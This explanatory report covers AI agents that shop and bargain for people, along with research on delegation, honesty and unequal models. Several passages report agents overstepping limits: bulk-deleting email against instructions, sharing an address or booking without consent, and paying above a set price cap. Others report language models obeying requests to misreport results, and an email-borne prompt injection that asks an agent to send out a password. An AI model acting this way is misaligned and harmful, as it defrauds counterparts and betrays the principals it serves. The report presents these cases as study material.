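# AI agents dealing with each other on people's behalf: bargaining, security and trust

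## What changes when agents deal with agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending offers or paying, rather than only answering questions. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its counterpart is the party on the other side of a deal, whether human or agent. Shoppers have begun to send agents to find and buy goods, and some large firms use them to bargain with suppliers. Estate agents and purchasing managers have long done this kind of work for others, but software has started doing it only recently, and its use on both sides of the same deal is newer still.

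*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent works. The agent passes the user's request to a language model together with other text, such as standing instructions, the user's profile and notes from earlier sessions. The model produces text that may include a call to a tool, which is ordinary software that carries out an action such as searching the web, opening a file or sending a message. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

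### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose a woman wants a used camera, a man has one to sell, and each sends an agent. Her instructions name the camera, a delivery date and a maximum price of $80. His set a minimum of $50. Her agent finds his listing and offers $55, his agent asks for $75, and after a few more messages they agree on $65. Something close to this has already happened among employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) recounts how their agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in workplace chat channels without the owners taking part.

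The $80 and the $50 are reservation prices, the worst prices the buyer and the seller would accept. The gap between them, here $30, is the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides split it. If *b* is the buyer's ceiling, *s* the seller's floor and *p* the price, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. At $65 each side gains $15, while at $78 the seller gains $28 and the buyer $2. The total is $30 at any price between the two limits and zero if the talks fail. A seller's agent that learns of the $80 can hold out for $79, so each side has reason to hide its limit.

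The agent can then pay in two ways. ChatGPT and Google's agent use a commerce protocol, a standard procedure through which the store hands its checkout to the agent. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, browses, fills the cart, completes the forms and pays on the store's ordinary web pages, as a shopper would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks both routes across the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants over Black Friday and Cyber Monday. In the week of 23 November, 80% of agents' orders on the network went through store pages, up from 15% in the week of 7 September, before Forter first detected Muse.

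Most of these purchases involve no bargaining, because the store posts a price and the agent accepts or declines it. The principal's limit still matters. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Such a cap limits the loss from a mistake, but it is cruder than a reservation price because the same cap applies to a television worth $120 to the shopper and a blender worth $30.

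### Five differences from exchange between people

A shopper in a store sees each offer and can change her mind, but a principal who sends an agent has to put her wishes into words beforehand. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) mentions users whose agents sent a home address to a buyer from Facebook Marketplace, or booked a hotel, without their consent. Explicit instructions can also fail. Stewart Gloster and colleagues recount that Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an agent to confirm with her before it acted on her email. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. A human assistant might also have misunderstood her, but would probably have checked with her at some point during the deletions.

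Messages can also act as commands. A person reading a stranger's note knows that a stranger wrote it, but a language model receives the note and its principal's request as text in the same input and can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Stewart Gloster and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the agent to pause its task and send the mailbox password to an outside address. They also cite the programmer Simon Willison's list of three conditions that together make an agent dangerous: access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources, and a way to communicate with the outside. A shopping agent meets all three almost by definition, since it holds a card number and an address, reads product pages and sellers' messages, and can write back and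 pay.

Because agents are fast and numerous, they make smaller deals worth bargaining over. In a podcast interview that 鲍 reported in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, said that large firms used to ignore purchases under $50,000. A small supplier could bill one of them $40,000 without being challenged, because nobody had time to object. Now an agent haggles over the bill. Keil sells such agents, but the reasoning doesn't depend on his word. If an extra negotiation costs almost nothing, it is worth holding even over a small sum.

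The same speed leaves less room for a person to step in. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) compare agents' bargaining with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse widely thought to have come from automated trading, and expect that personal assistants may come to negotiate at a similar pace, though this remains conjecture. Purchases in ordinary shopping are far less connected to one another than trades on a stock exchange, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about unattended systems than as a forecast of a crash in consumer prices.

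If two people use the same assistant to bargain with each other, one model writes both sides of the conversation. This is likely to be common because a few products dominate. Muse alone placed 53% of the agents' orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November. A sentence that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the others, and a seller can rehearse against a copy of the buyer's agent before the real talks start. It is also unclear whose interests a shared disposition favours. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which employees' agents swapped books. The more cooperative agents sometimes knowingly took a worse swap so that every participant would get a book. This helped the group, but an employee who wanted the best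 available book might have objected.

Finally, it is hard to tell whom an agent serves. A shop employee clearly works for the shop, but a shopper who asks an AI assistant for a suitcase cannot see whether the suggestion best fits her needs or whether the suitcase's maker paid for it to be recommended. In Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), Katherine Black, a retail consultant at Kearney, imagines advertisers bidding to be included in what agents consider.

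A merchant, in turn, needs to know who placed an order. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, splits this into three questions: which agent it is, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to place the order. He adds that if a shell company stands behind an agent, even a perfect credential does not identify a real person. Payment firms are developing mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits.

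### Competence, loyalty and redress

These differences affect trust in separate ways, and it helps to split trust into three questions: whether the agent is competent, whether it is loyal to its principal, and whether the principal can get redress if the deal goes wrong.

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports a simple test of competence that Visa ran in the autumn of 2026. Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, over 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. The agents had this trouble with everyday goods, and they would presumably have done worse against a counterpart that was trying to get the better of them.

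An agent's loyalty depends partly on who pays for it. Muse is free to use, and Meta hopes to cover its running costs with fees on the purchases Muse completes, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Such fees reward Meta when a shopper buys, even when she would do better to wait. This gives Meta a motive to steer shoppers towards buying, but it is not evidence that Muse does so.

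Ahead of a partnership with Google, Target changed its terms to treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. In a survey of 2,000 US adults for the payments company Spreedly, 31% did not know who is responsible when an AI purchase goes wrong (Pincovski, 2026, *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*).

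The three questions can have different answers for the same deal, and the principal often cannot tell from the result what went wrong. Say the camera costs her $79. Her agent may have bargained badly, its maker may earn a percentage of the price, or the seller's agent may have slipped it an instruction. She sees only the price, and each case has a different remedy.

### How far agents already buy and negotiate

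Figures for AI in shopping run from a fraction of one per cent to a fifth of online sales, mainly because they count different things. The State of AI Report separates influence, where a model helped someone decide, from agentic checkout, where the agent completed the purchase. Salesforce attributed $262 billion of $1.29 trillion in online holiday sales, about 20%, to influence by AI and agents. The consultancy Bain puts purchases completed by agents at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

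The Black Friday weekend of 2026 was the first with widely available agents that could pay. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, agents placed about $20 million in orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payment processor Stripe, Landymore reports. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, two thousand times as much. Link carries only part of Stripe's agent business, iProUP notes, so agents' true share of Stripe's payments is somewhat higher, though still very small.

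Agent orders are growing fast from that base. Forter counted 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season, largely because agents bought so little in 2025. Sources disagree on the size of these orders. Bain's two percentages imply that an agent's order is about half the size of an average one, while on Forter's network it is more than twice as large, at $218 against $98 for direct purchases. The two presumably cover different shops and periods. Merchants' own records will not resolve the disagreement soon, because 12% of merchants in a survey for PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* could not distinguish agents' visits from people's at all.

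Firms have gone further than shoppers in letting agents negotiate. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Vertice (2026), which sells purchasing software, says its agent has carried out more than 4,000 live negotiations over software contracts, covering $500 million in spending and saving an average of 18%. The figures come from a product launch, and it is unclear what the savings are measured against. Firms tend to give agents authority in stages. Keil described customers who begin by approving every round that Lio's agent proposes, then let it settle purchases of a few thousand dollars alone, and later raise the limit to tens or hundreds of thousands. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps human engineers in the process.

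In most of this live use, only one side is known to have an agent. Shoppers' agents face a posted price, and a firm's purchasing agent may well be writing to a salesperson. Bargaining between agents is still mostly limited to pilots and research, such as Anthropic's trials among its staff and a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with restaurants' agents. Anthropic is preparing for more of this. The Insider reports that the company has consulted law firms about how hard an agent should push, when it should check with its user and how far it should trust other agents. Anthropic declined to comment.

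Payments by AI agents have moved a little beyond the pilot stage. Birch lists live transactions by Visa with more than 30 European banks and merchants, and a demonstration in Denmark of a first payment by an agent.

Forecasts for buying through AI agents are far higher than the levels recorded so far. Merchants in the PYMNTS survey expect agents to complete 13% of digital sales within two years, about 65 times the share of value that Bain measures now. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that AI-driven commerce in the United States will grow from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion by 2030, or 15% of online sales. The same firm expects purchases that agents complete from start to finish to reach only $1.44 billion in 2026, according to Digiday, so most of the $50 billion must come from people who took a model's advice and then made the purchase themselves. Gartner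 makes the boldest forecast, quoted in Vertice's launch notice, that AI agents will act as intermediaries in 90% of buying between firms by 2028. That total might include agents that only draft emails for a purchasing manager as well as agents that sign contracts.

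## How people behave when an agent bargains or reports for them

Few people yet use agents for real bargaining, so the best evidence on how delegation changes people's behaviour comes from experiments in which some participants do a task themselves and others instruct a machine to do it. Economists have used these experiments to measure how good a deal people get, and behavioural scientists to measure how honest they are.

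### Haggling over a used car

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to instruct AI agents to haggle over a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles and no accidents. Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, which then traded offers over several rounds with agents that other participants had instructed. A buyer who walked away could buy from a dealer for $22,000, and a seller who walked away could trade the car in for $18,000. These reservation prices gave every pair of agents a surplus of $4,000 to divide, and neither side gained anything if the talks failed.

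The researchers paid each participant a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 their two agents gained on average. Someone whose agents split the surplus evenly in both roles earned $2, and nobody could earn more than $4. Everyone therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste, such as dislike of risk, should not have affected the prices. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting their own instructions. For comparison, people also haggled over the same car directly with each other in real time, each as either buyer or seller.

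In the *Agentic Interactions* (2026) experiment, delegating to agents did not even out the results. One might have expected it to, because a language model has no temper to lose and no embarrassment about asking for more, whoever sends it. Whether delegation widened the gaps is less certain. According to the abstract, results varied "if anything" more between agents than between people, and Imas's slides on the experiment describe the spread among people as similar to the agents', if not smaller.

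A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so prices would have varied somewhat even if all participants had written the same instructions. To separate this chance variation from the effect of the instructions, Imas and colleagues matched the agents with different counterparts. Some agents did consistently better than others, which chance alone would not explain, and the differences depended on who had written their instructions. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more.

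The agents knew nothing about their principals' characteristics, yet gender and personality helped to predict how well an agent did. Sometimes the effect was the opposite of that seen in bargaining between people, so a trait that helps someone bargain directly can hurt when they instruct an agent. Imas estimates that individual characteristics explain about 16.9% of the variation. Embeddings, which turn a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, explain 63%, presumably because they capture what the instructions contained. Much of what makes an instruction good or bad would then have little to do with the traits the researchers measured. However, some of the difference may arise because a long list of numbers can fit more variation than a handful of personality scores, even when many of the numbers are irrelevant.

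Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". They found that it varied between people in predictable ways, and they regard it as a new source of economic inequality. The comparison with direct haggling has a weakness, because participants who wrote instructions could rehearse for as long as they wanted, while those who haggled directly had to respond as offers came in. Some of the differences between agents may therefore reflect how much people tested them, and a busy shopper would probably test less than a paid participant.

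### How a loose instruction becomes a poor deal

Imas and colleagues treat the instruction as a contract between principal and agent. No contract covers every situation. People who hire an estate agent usually address this with a commission, which gives the agent a reason to push for a higher price even where the contract doesn't mention it. A language model earns no commission, so when its instructions leave something out, it falls back on dispositions from its training, which the principal cannot inspect beforehand. Imas and colleagues call this problem "specification hazard".

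An experiment published by Google DeepMind gives some idea of how language models bargain by default. Qian and Zhu (2026) had 216 people, several language models and a set of Bayesian agents, which use probabilities to calculate their offers, play a multiplayer bargaining game under the same conditions. The people and the language models earned similar totals within their own groups. The people proposed trades that fitted norms of fairness, which other players were more likely to turn down. The models made cautious offers full of concessions, which other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents made aggressive offers and were often refused, but still earned the most. A habit of conceding does little harm when the counterpart has it too, but a principal who leaves her agent to its defaults could lose a good deal to an agent with firm instructions.

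The Camry shows how this might happen. Suppose a buyer writes only that she wants the car at a fair price. Such cars sell for between $18,000 and $22,000, so her agent opens in the middle, at $20,000. The seller's agent, told to start high, asks for $22,000. If they meet halfway, she pays $21,000 and keeps $1,000 of the $4,000 surplus. If she had told an equally skilled agent to open at $18,500, meeting halfway would have meant a price of $20,250 and left her with $1,750.

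Strict instructions can also cause bargaining to fail. An agent told never to exceed $19,000 cannot reach a deal with a seller's agent that may not go below $19,500, even if both principals would have gained from a deal at $20,000. Such failures may be one reason results in the experiment bunched at zero as well as at an even split. Participants also had to write a single playbook for different cars and prices, so a fixed dollar limit could be a mistake. A ceiling of $19,000 makes sense for a car worth $20,000 but is useless for one worth $25,000, whereas a ceiling of 90% of the dealer's price works for both.

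An agent may disobey even a clear limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000, and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Better-worded instructions might not have prevented this, but software that blocks any payment above the limit would have. This is one argument for the crude spending caps that some shops already offer.

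Better models do not seem to make up for weak instructions, since results changed little when Imas and colleagues tried them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, by contrast, negotiating instructions mattered little among the company's employees, perhaps because Claude interviewed each of them and Anthropic wrote the agent's prompt from the answers. People who write badly may still answer questions well. If so, makers of shopping agents could reduce the advantage of people who write well by asking users good questions before bargaining starts. The maker would then decide which questions to ask and what to assume when the user has no answer, and Imas notes that the platform also brings its own subjectivity to a deal.

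The unequal results matter more when an agent uses the same instruction for many deals. Someone with a poor standing instruction loses a little on every purchase and has no reason to change it as long as each price looks plausible, whereas someone who haggles badly at a car dealer's loses money once and may do better the next time.

### Cheating at dice through a machine

People may find it easier to have an agent lie for them than to lie themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 13 experiments. The researchers reasoned that people often pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. They also reasoned that telling a machine to maximise profit makes self-deception easier than telling it exactly which false number to report, because the person never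 has to mention the lie.

The researchers used a standard test of honesty. Each participant watched the same ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

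| Who reported, and on what instruction | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered the ten results | Every report matched the roll | about 95% |
| A program, on explicit rules | Set the number to report for each face of the die | Every number matched its face | about 75% |
| A program, on examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports to train it | Choosing the set with accurate reports | about 50% |
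| A program, on a broad goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Even explicit rules reduced it, which the researchers had not expected. In a second experiment with 801 participants, 205 had to report the rolls themselves and 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, regardless of how they could give instructions, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

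The 15% figure may understate how many people meant to stay honest, because only participants who turned the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest. If people had set the seven-position dial at random, one in seven, or 14%, would have passed. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they relabelled the ends of the dial and when they measured how high the reports were instead of sorting people into categories. Neither check rules out careless settings, since these also inflate the reports. Still, nearly everyone who reported in person was careful and honest, so it is unlikely that most people with a dial set it carelessly. The broad goal probably did encourage cheating.

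Companies also give software broad goals. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing programs that, given only the goal of maximising profit, urged drivers to relocate to create a shortage and push up fares.

### When the delegate receives a dishonest request

People usually instruct a shopping agent in ordinary sentences rather than with a dial, so the third of the four main studies is more relevant to commerce. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for reporting the die rolls, once for a human agent and once for a machine. Participants classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the level that explicit rules had produced. Independent readers put the share at 40%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

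The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and gave the principals' instructions to them and to language models. Both people and models nearly always complied with a request for honest reports. When a principal wanted every roll reported as a six, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 79%. People complied only about 40% of the time, although they earned money for following instructions. To check whether differences in wording explained the gap, the researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, and found that the models still cheated and many people still refused.

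A fourth study used a tax game instead of a dice game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35% of the declared amount, and participants kept all of any income they left undeclared. Here, participants who wrote instructions for an agent did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

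In 145 instructions, principals asked for no income to be declared. Models obeyed 61% of the time and people 26%. Both refused outright equally often, declaring the full income in 35% of cases. The gap arose because people compromised more, declaring part of the income 39% of the time, compared with 4% for the models. A human delegate who dislikes an order may water it down, so the principal gains less from giving it, while the models nearly always followed the order completely or refused it.

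Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse to cheat. They wrote three reminders: a general one about fairness and integrity, one stating that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each reminder either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the principal's message. The prohibition at the end of the principal's message worked best. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the reminders, but the other three models kept cheating in most cases unless they received the prohibition there.

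This is a problem for commerce, because a principal who wants her agent to lie will not add a sentence forbidding it. The company that runs the agent would have to foresee the lie and add the prohibition to her message. A ban on misreporting dice is easy to write, but a marketplace's ban would need to cover a car's mileage, a camera's condition, invented rival offers and any other lie a seller might tell.

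### From dice to sales

The sums in these experiments were tiny. Lying on every roll brought in an extra 25 cents, and the largest possible bonus for haggling was $4. A seller who hides a fault in a car may gain hundreds of dollars but also risks a refund claim, and it is hard to predict which would influence him more. Results on the die-roll test have predicted conduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. But the people in those studies did the cheating themselves, so this is weaker evidence about people who have an agent cheat for them.

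The participants also cheated anonymously, and in the dice game only the researchers lost money. A visible victim seems to have made only a modest difference. In the tax game, where the Red Cross lost money, about 22% of the instructions still asked for some cheating. A real sale through an agent adds a counterpart who can complain and a written record. Asking a brother to lie about a car leaves little trace, but an instruction typed to an agent may stay on a company's servers for years. Köbis and colleagues mention that such records could limit dishonesty through machines. The records would only deter people who expect someone to look at them.

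Bargaining also has its own conventions about truth, which die-roll and tax-reporting tasks don't reproduce. If a buyer would pay $80 for a camera but says her limit is $60, she is saying something false, but most hagglers expect and forgive it. A seller who claims that a broken camera works comes close to fraud. We can't infer from a model's readiness to misreport a die roll whether it would treat requests to make these two claims differently, as a useful negotiating agent would have to.

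Developers have since replaced all four models. Later ones may refuse dishonest requests more often, but the study gives no reason to assume so, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to correct with a reminder. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models to put more weight on pleasing users, at the expense of ethical caution. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the 98% figure comes from three of them on one task.

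Other experiments have found that delegation improved people's conduct. Köbis and colleagues cite 2022 work by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, who found that delegating to artificial agents fostered prosocial behaviour in a collective risk dilemma, a game in which group members pay into a common fund to avert a loss that would hit them all. The result may not carry over to haggling, because the players of that game share an interest in the outcome, while a buyer and a seller share an interest in reaching a deal but, once they are sure of one, every dollar that one gains the other loses.

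The amount of dishonesty in a market also depends on how many people delegate. Köbis and colleagues point out that dishonest requests could multiply simply because delegation becomes easy and frequent, even if each principal is no more dishonest than before. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of their participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. This reluctance may fade if agents get better results. In the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), the 243 participants preferred an AI that only advised them, although groups did best when their members could hand over the negotiation.

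A principal can also end up with a dishonest agent without asking for one. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing each agent's past die-roll reports. People preferred the dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A purchasing manager who hires whichever agent has saved other firms the most money makes a similar choice, though he may be unable to tell whether the savings came from skill or from lies.

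## When one side has the better agent: Anthropic's Project Deal

Two people who give their agents equally good instructions may still get different prices if the agents run on different models. The difference in ability between the two sides' models is the capability gap. Anthropic measured its effect in Project Deal, a week-long market it ran among staff at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Earlier research on bargaining between agents had mostly used imaginary goods, but the agents in Project Deal traded real belongings that their owners later handed over.

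### A week of trading without people

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each had $100 to spend. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person's agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic wrote the agents' instructions from these interviews.

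The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat service. A program cycled through them at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer for someone else's or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language with no set procedure. Once trading began, the people they represented could not approve a price or answer a question. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents this way outside an experiment.

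In the run whose deals counted, the agents closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste well but evidently didn't know what he owned. Of the participants Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### How Anthropic isolated the model's effect

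Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the two mixed runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Random assignment made the comparison fair, since people who pay for a better agent may also own better things or set better prices. Participants did not learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they had answered a survey. The real run was one of the all-Opus runs, so nobody lost money by having Haiku.

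Anthropic drew the models separately for each mixed run, so some people had Opus in one and Haiku in the other. To estimate the effect on the number of deals, it compared each person's results between the two runs. This removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as how desirable the person's goods were. For prices, Anthropic compared sales of the same item across runs, which was possible for the 161 items that sold at least twice. In simplified form, its estimate was:

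price = item's usual price + adjustment for the run + $2.68 × *S* − $2.45 × *B*

Here *S* is 1 if Opus represented the seller and 0 if Haiku did, and *B* is defined the same way for the buyer. The formula assumes that a seller gains as much from having Opus when the buyer has Haiku as when the buyer has Opus.

### What the better model was worth

People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. dgallitelli, a blogger who worked through the study's technical appendix, gives counts that add up to 364 deals in the two mixed runs. Since every deal has a buyer and a seller, the average person took part in about five deals per run, so two more is a large difference. Some of these extra deals probably came at the expense of Haiku users, because two agents can't buy the same item. Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, though this fell just short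 of statistical significance, the usual standard for ruling out chance.

On average, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These gains are about 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. Anthropic compares them with the median price of $12, which puts them at a fifth or more, but the average price is a better comparison because a few expensive items raise both it and the average gain. Over five deals, the gain comes to roughly $13 a person.

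The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how the model could affect the price. Opus asked for $60, several agents bid against each other, and the ruby sold for $65. Haiku asked for $40, and the buyer bargained it down to $35. The lower opening price may have cost the seller more than the haggling did, since a buyer has little reason to offer $60 for something listed at $40 unless other bidders push the price up.

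Anthropic also reports that items sold for an average of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The gap of $5.55 is more than twice the $2.45 that the formula gives for replacing an Opus buyer with a Haiku buyer, probably because these are plain averages over different goods, so a pairing that happened to trade a snowboard has a higher average. According to dgallitelli, Haiku sellers received $18.84 on average from Opus buyers, slightly more than Opus sellers did, although Opus got higher prices when both models sold the same item.

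The estimates for the same item also have a weakness, because Opus was assigned at random but the completed deals were not a random sample. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers or cheap sellers, part of the $2.68 and the $2.45 reflects their searching rather than their haggling. Anthropic warns that the estimates might then overstate the effect, though the agent's principal would benefit from the better price either way.

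### A folding bicycle for $65 or $38

One participant, Rowan, had told Claude to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. Rowan's agent advertised for any kind of bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. An agent for another participant, Celine, offered a folding bicycle, about ten years old and in need of repair, for around $75, negotiable. Rowan's agent pointed to the tyres and a latch and offered $55. Celine's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's agent accepted. Opus represented both sides in this sale. In another run, Haiku represented Celine and sold the same bicycle to Rowan for $38.

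If the $100 in the advertisement was Rowan's ceiling, the lower price raised Rowan's gain from $35 to $62, at Celine's expense.

Rowan's agent had also revealed its limit before anyone made an offer. Celine's agent could have asked for $95 but asked for $75 and hinted that it would take less. A used-bicycle dealer's agent might have pushed for more. Chance may explain part of the difference between the two sales, so the averages are better evidence that the model mattered.

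### What the participants noticed

After trading, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and rated the deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher.

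Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the rankings are weak evidence for this. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey would have missed a modest preference. The split was 17 to 11 in favour of Opus, so some people may have noticed.

Whether the nearly identical fairness ratings are stronger evidence depends on what the ends of the scale meant. If one end meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, Haiku buyers who noticed they had overpaid and Haiku sellers who noticed they had accepted too little would have pulled the average in opposite directions. That could have left it near 4.

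Even so, most people plausibly noticed nothing. Rowan could not tell from a $65 receipt that another agent might have paid $38. The loss was also small compared with other things that affect satisfaction with a purchase, such as whether the person wanted the item at all. Participants could at least compare four versions of the same market, which ordinary shoppers cannot do. To find out whether her agent bargains badly, a principal would need the prices other agents got for the same goods, and a marketplace is more likely to have those than she is.

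### Why tough instructions made little difference

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly to colleagues, while others told them to make very low opening offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who wanted aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Goods from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant.

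A higher asking price may itself be a form of tough bargaining, so controlling for it may remove part of the effect Anthropic was trying to measure. Or these people may only have owned more valuable things. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but telling an agent to sound tough evidently did little by itself. The numbers a participant chose may have mattered more, which would partly reconcile the result with Imas and colleagues' finding that instructions strongly affected prices. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between the two results.

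### How far Project Deal's results carry

The participants were volunteers from one company who knew they would meet their counterparts at work. One told Claude he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. They were spending money their employer had given them, which may have made them care less about a few dollars. In an ordinary market, more people want to win and fewer worry about seeming rude, so agents there would probably exploit a weak counterpart harder than these did.

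Anthropic did not add hostile agents either, so nobody tried to trick a counterpart into revealing its limit or planted instructions in a listing. It is unclear whether Opus would keep its advantage over Haiku against an agent built to deceive, or whether both would lose. The sums were also too small to predict what happens when agents bargain over a car, where 12% of the price is thousands of dollars and a person would probably check the deal before signing.

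Anthropic sells both of the models it tested, so evidence that the larger one gets better prices suits it commercially. The finding that people who got worse deals may not notice is less flattering. Other researchers should repeat the experiment with models from several companies, because two models from the same developer may behave in similar ways that make it easier for them to deal with each other.

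### Unequal agents in simulated shops

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already compared models from several companies, though in a simulation. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. They haggled over 50 real products (cars, electronics and houses), with five budgets for the buyer. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Talks ended when the buyer accepted or walked away, or after 30 rounds.

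To measure the effect of unequal agents, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as weak. They compared the pairings on the 39 negotiations that all of them had completed. The table applies the average discounts for three of the pairings to one product in their collection, a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596.

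| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Price of the Camry | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $26,188 | $4,592 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |

On these figures, using GPT-3.5 costs the buyer $842 and the seller $3,035. Across all 39 negotiations, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than a strong seller. The 7% to 14% is a fall in the sale price, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings. Profit can fall by a much larger percentage, as with the Camry, because the seller still has to cover the cost of the car.

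In Project Deal, Opus was worth about as much to a buyer as to a seller. The difference may come from the retail price. Where goods had one, two strong agents agreed on a discount of only 6%, so a weak buyer who paid full price would lose no more than that. A weak seller could give away the whole margin between retail price and cost. Project Deal's goods were mostly second-hand and had no retail price, so neither side had this limit on its losses.

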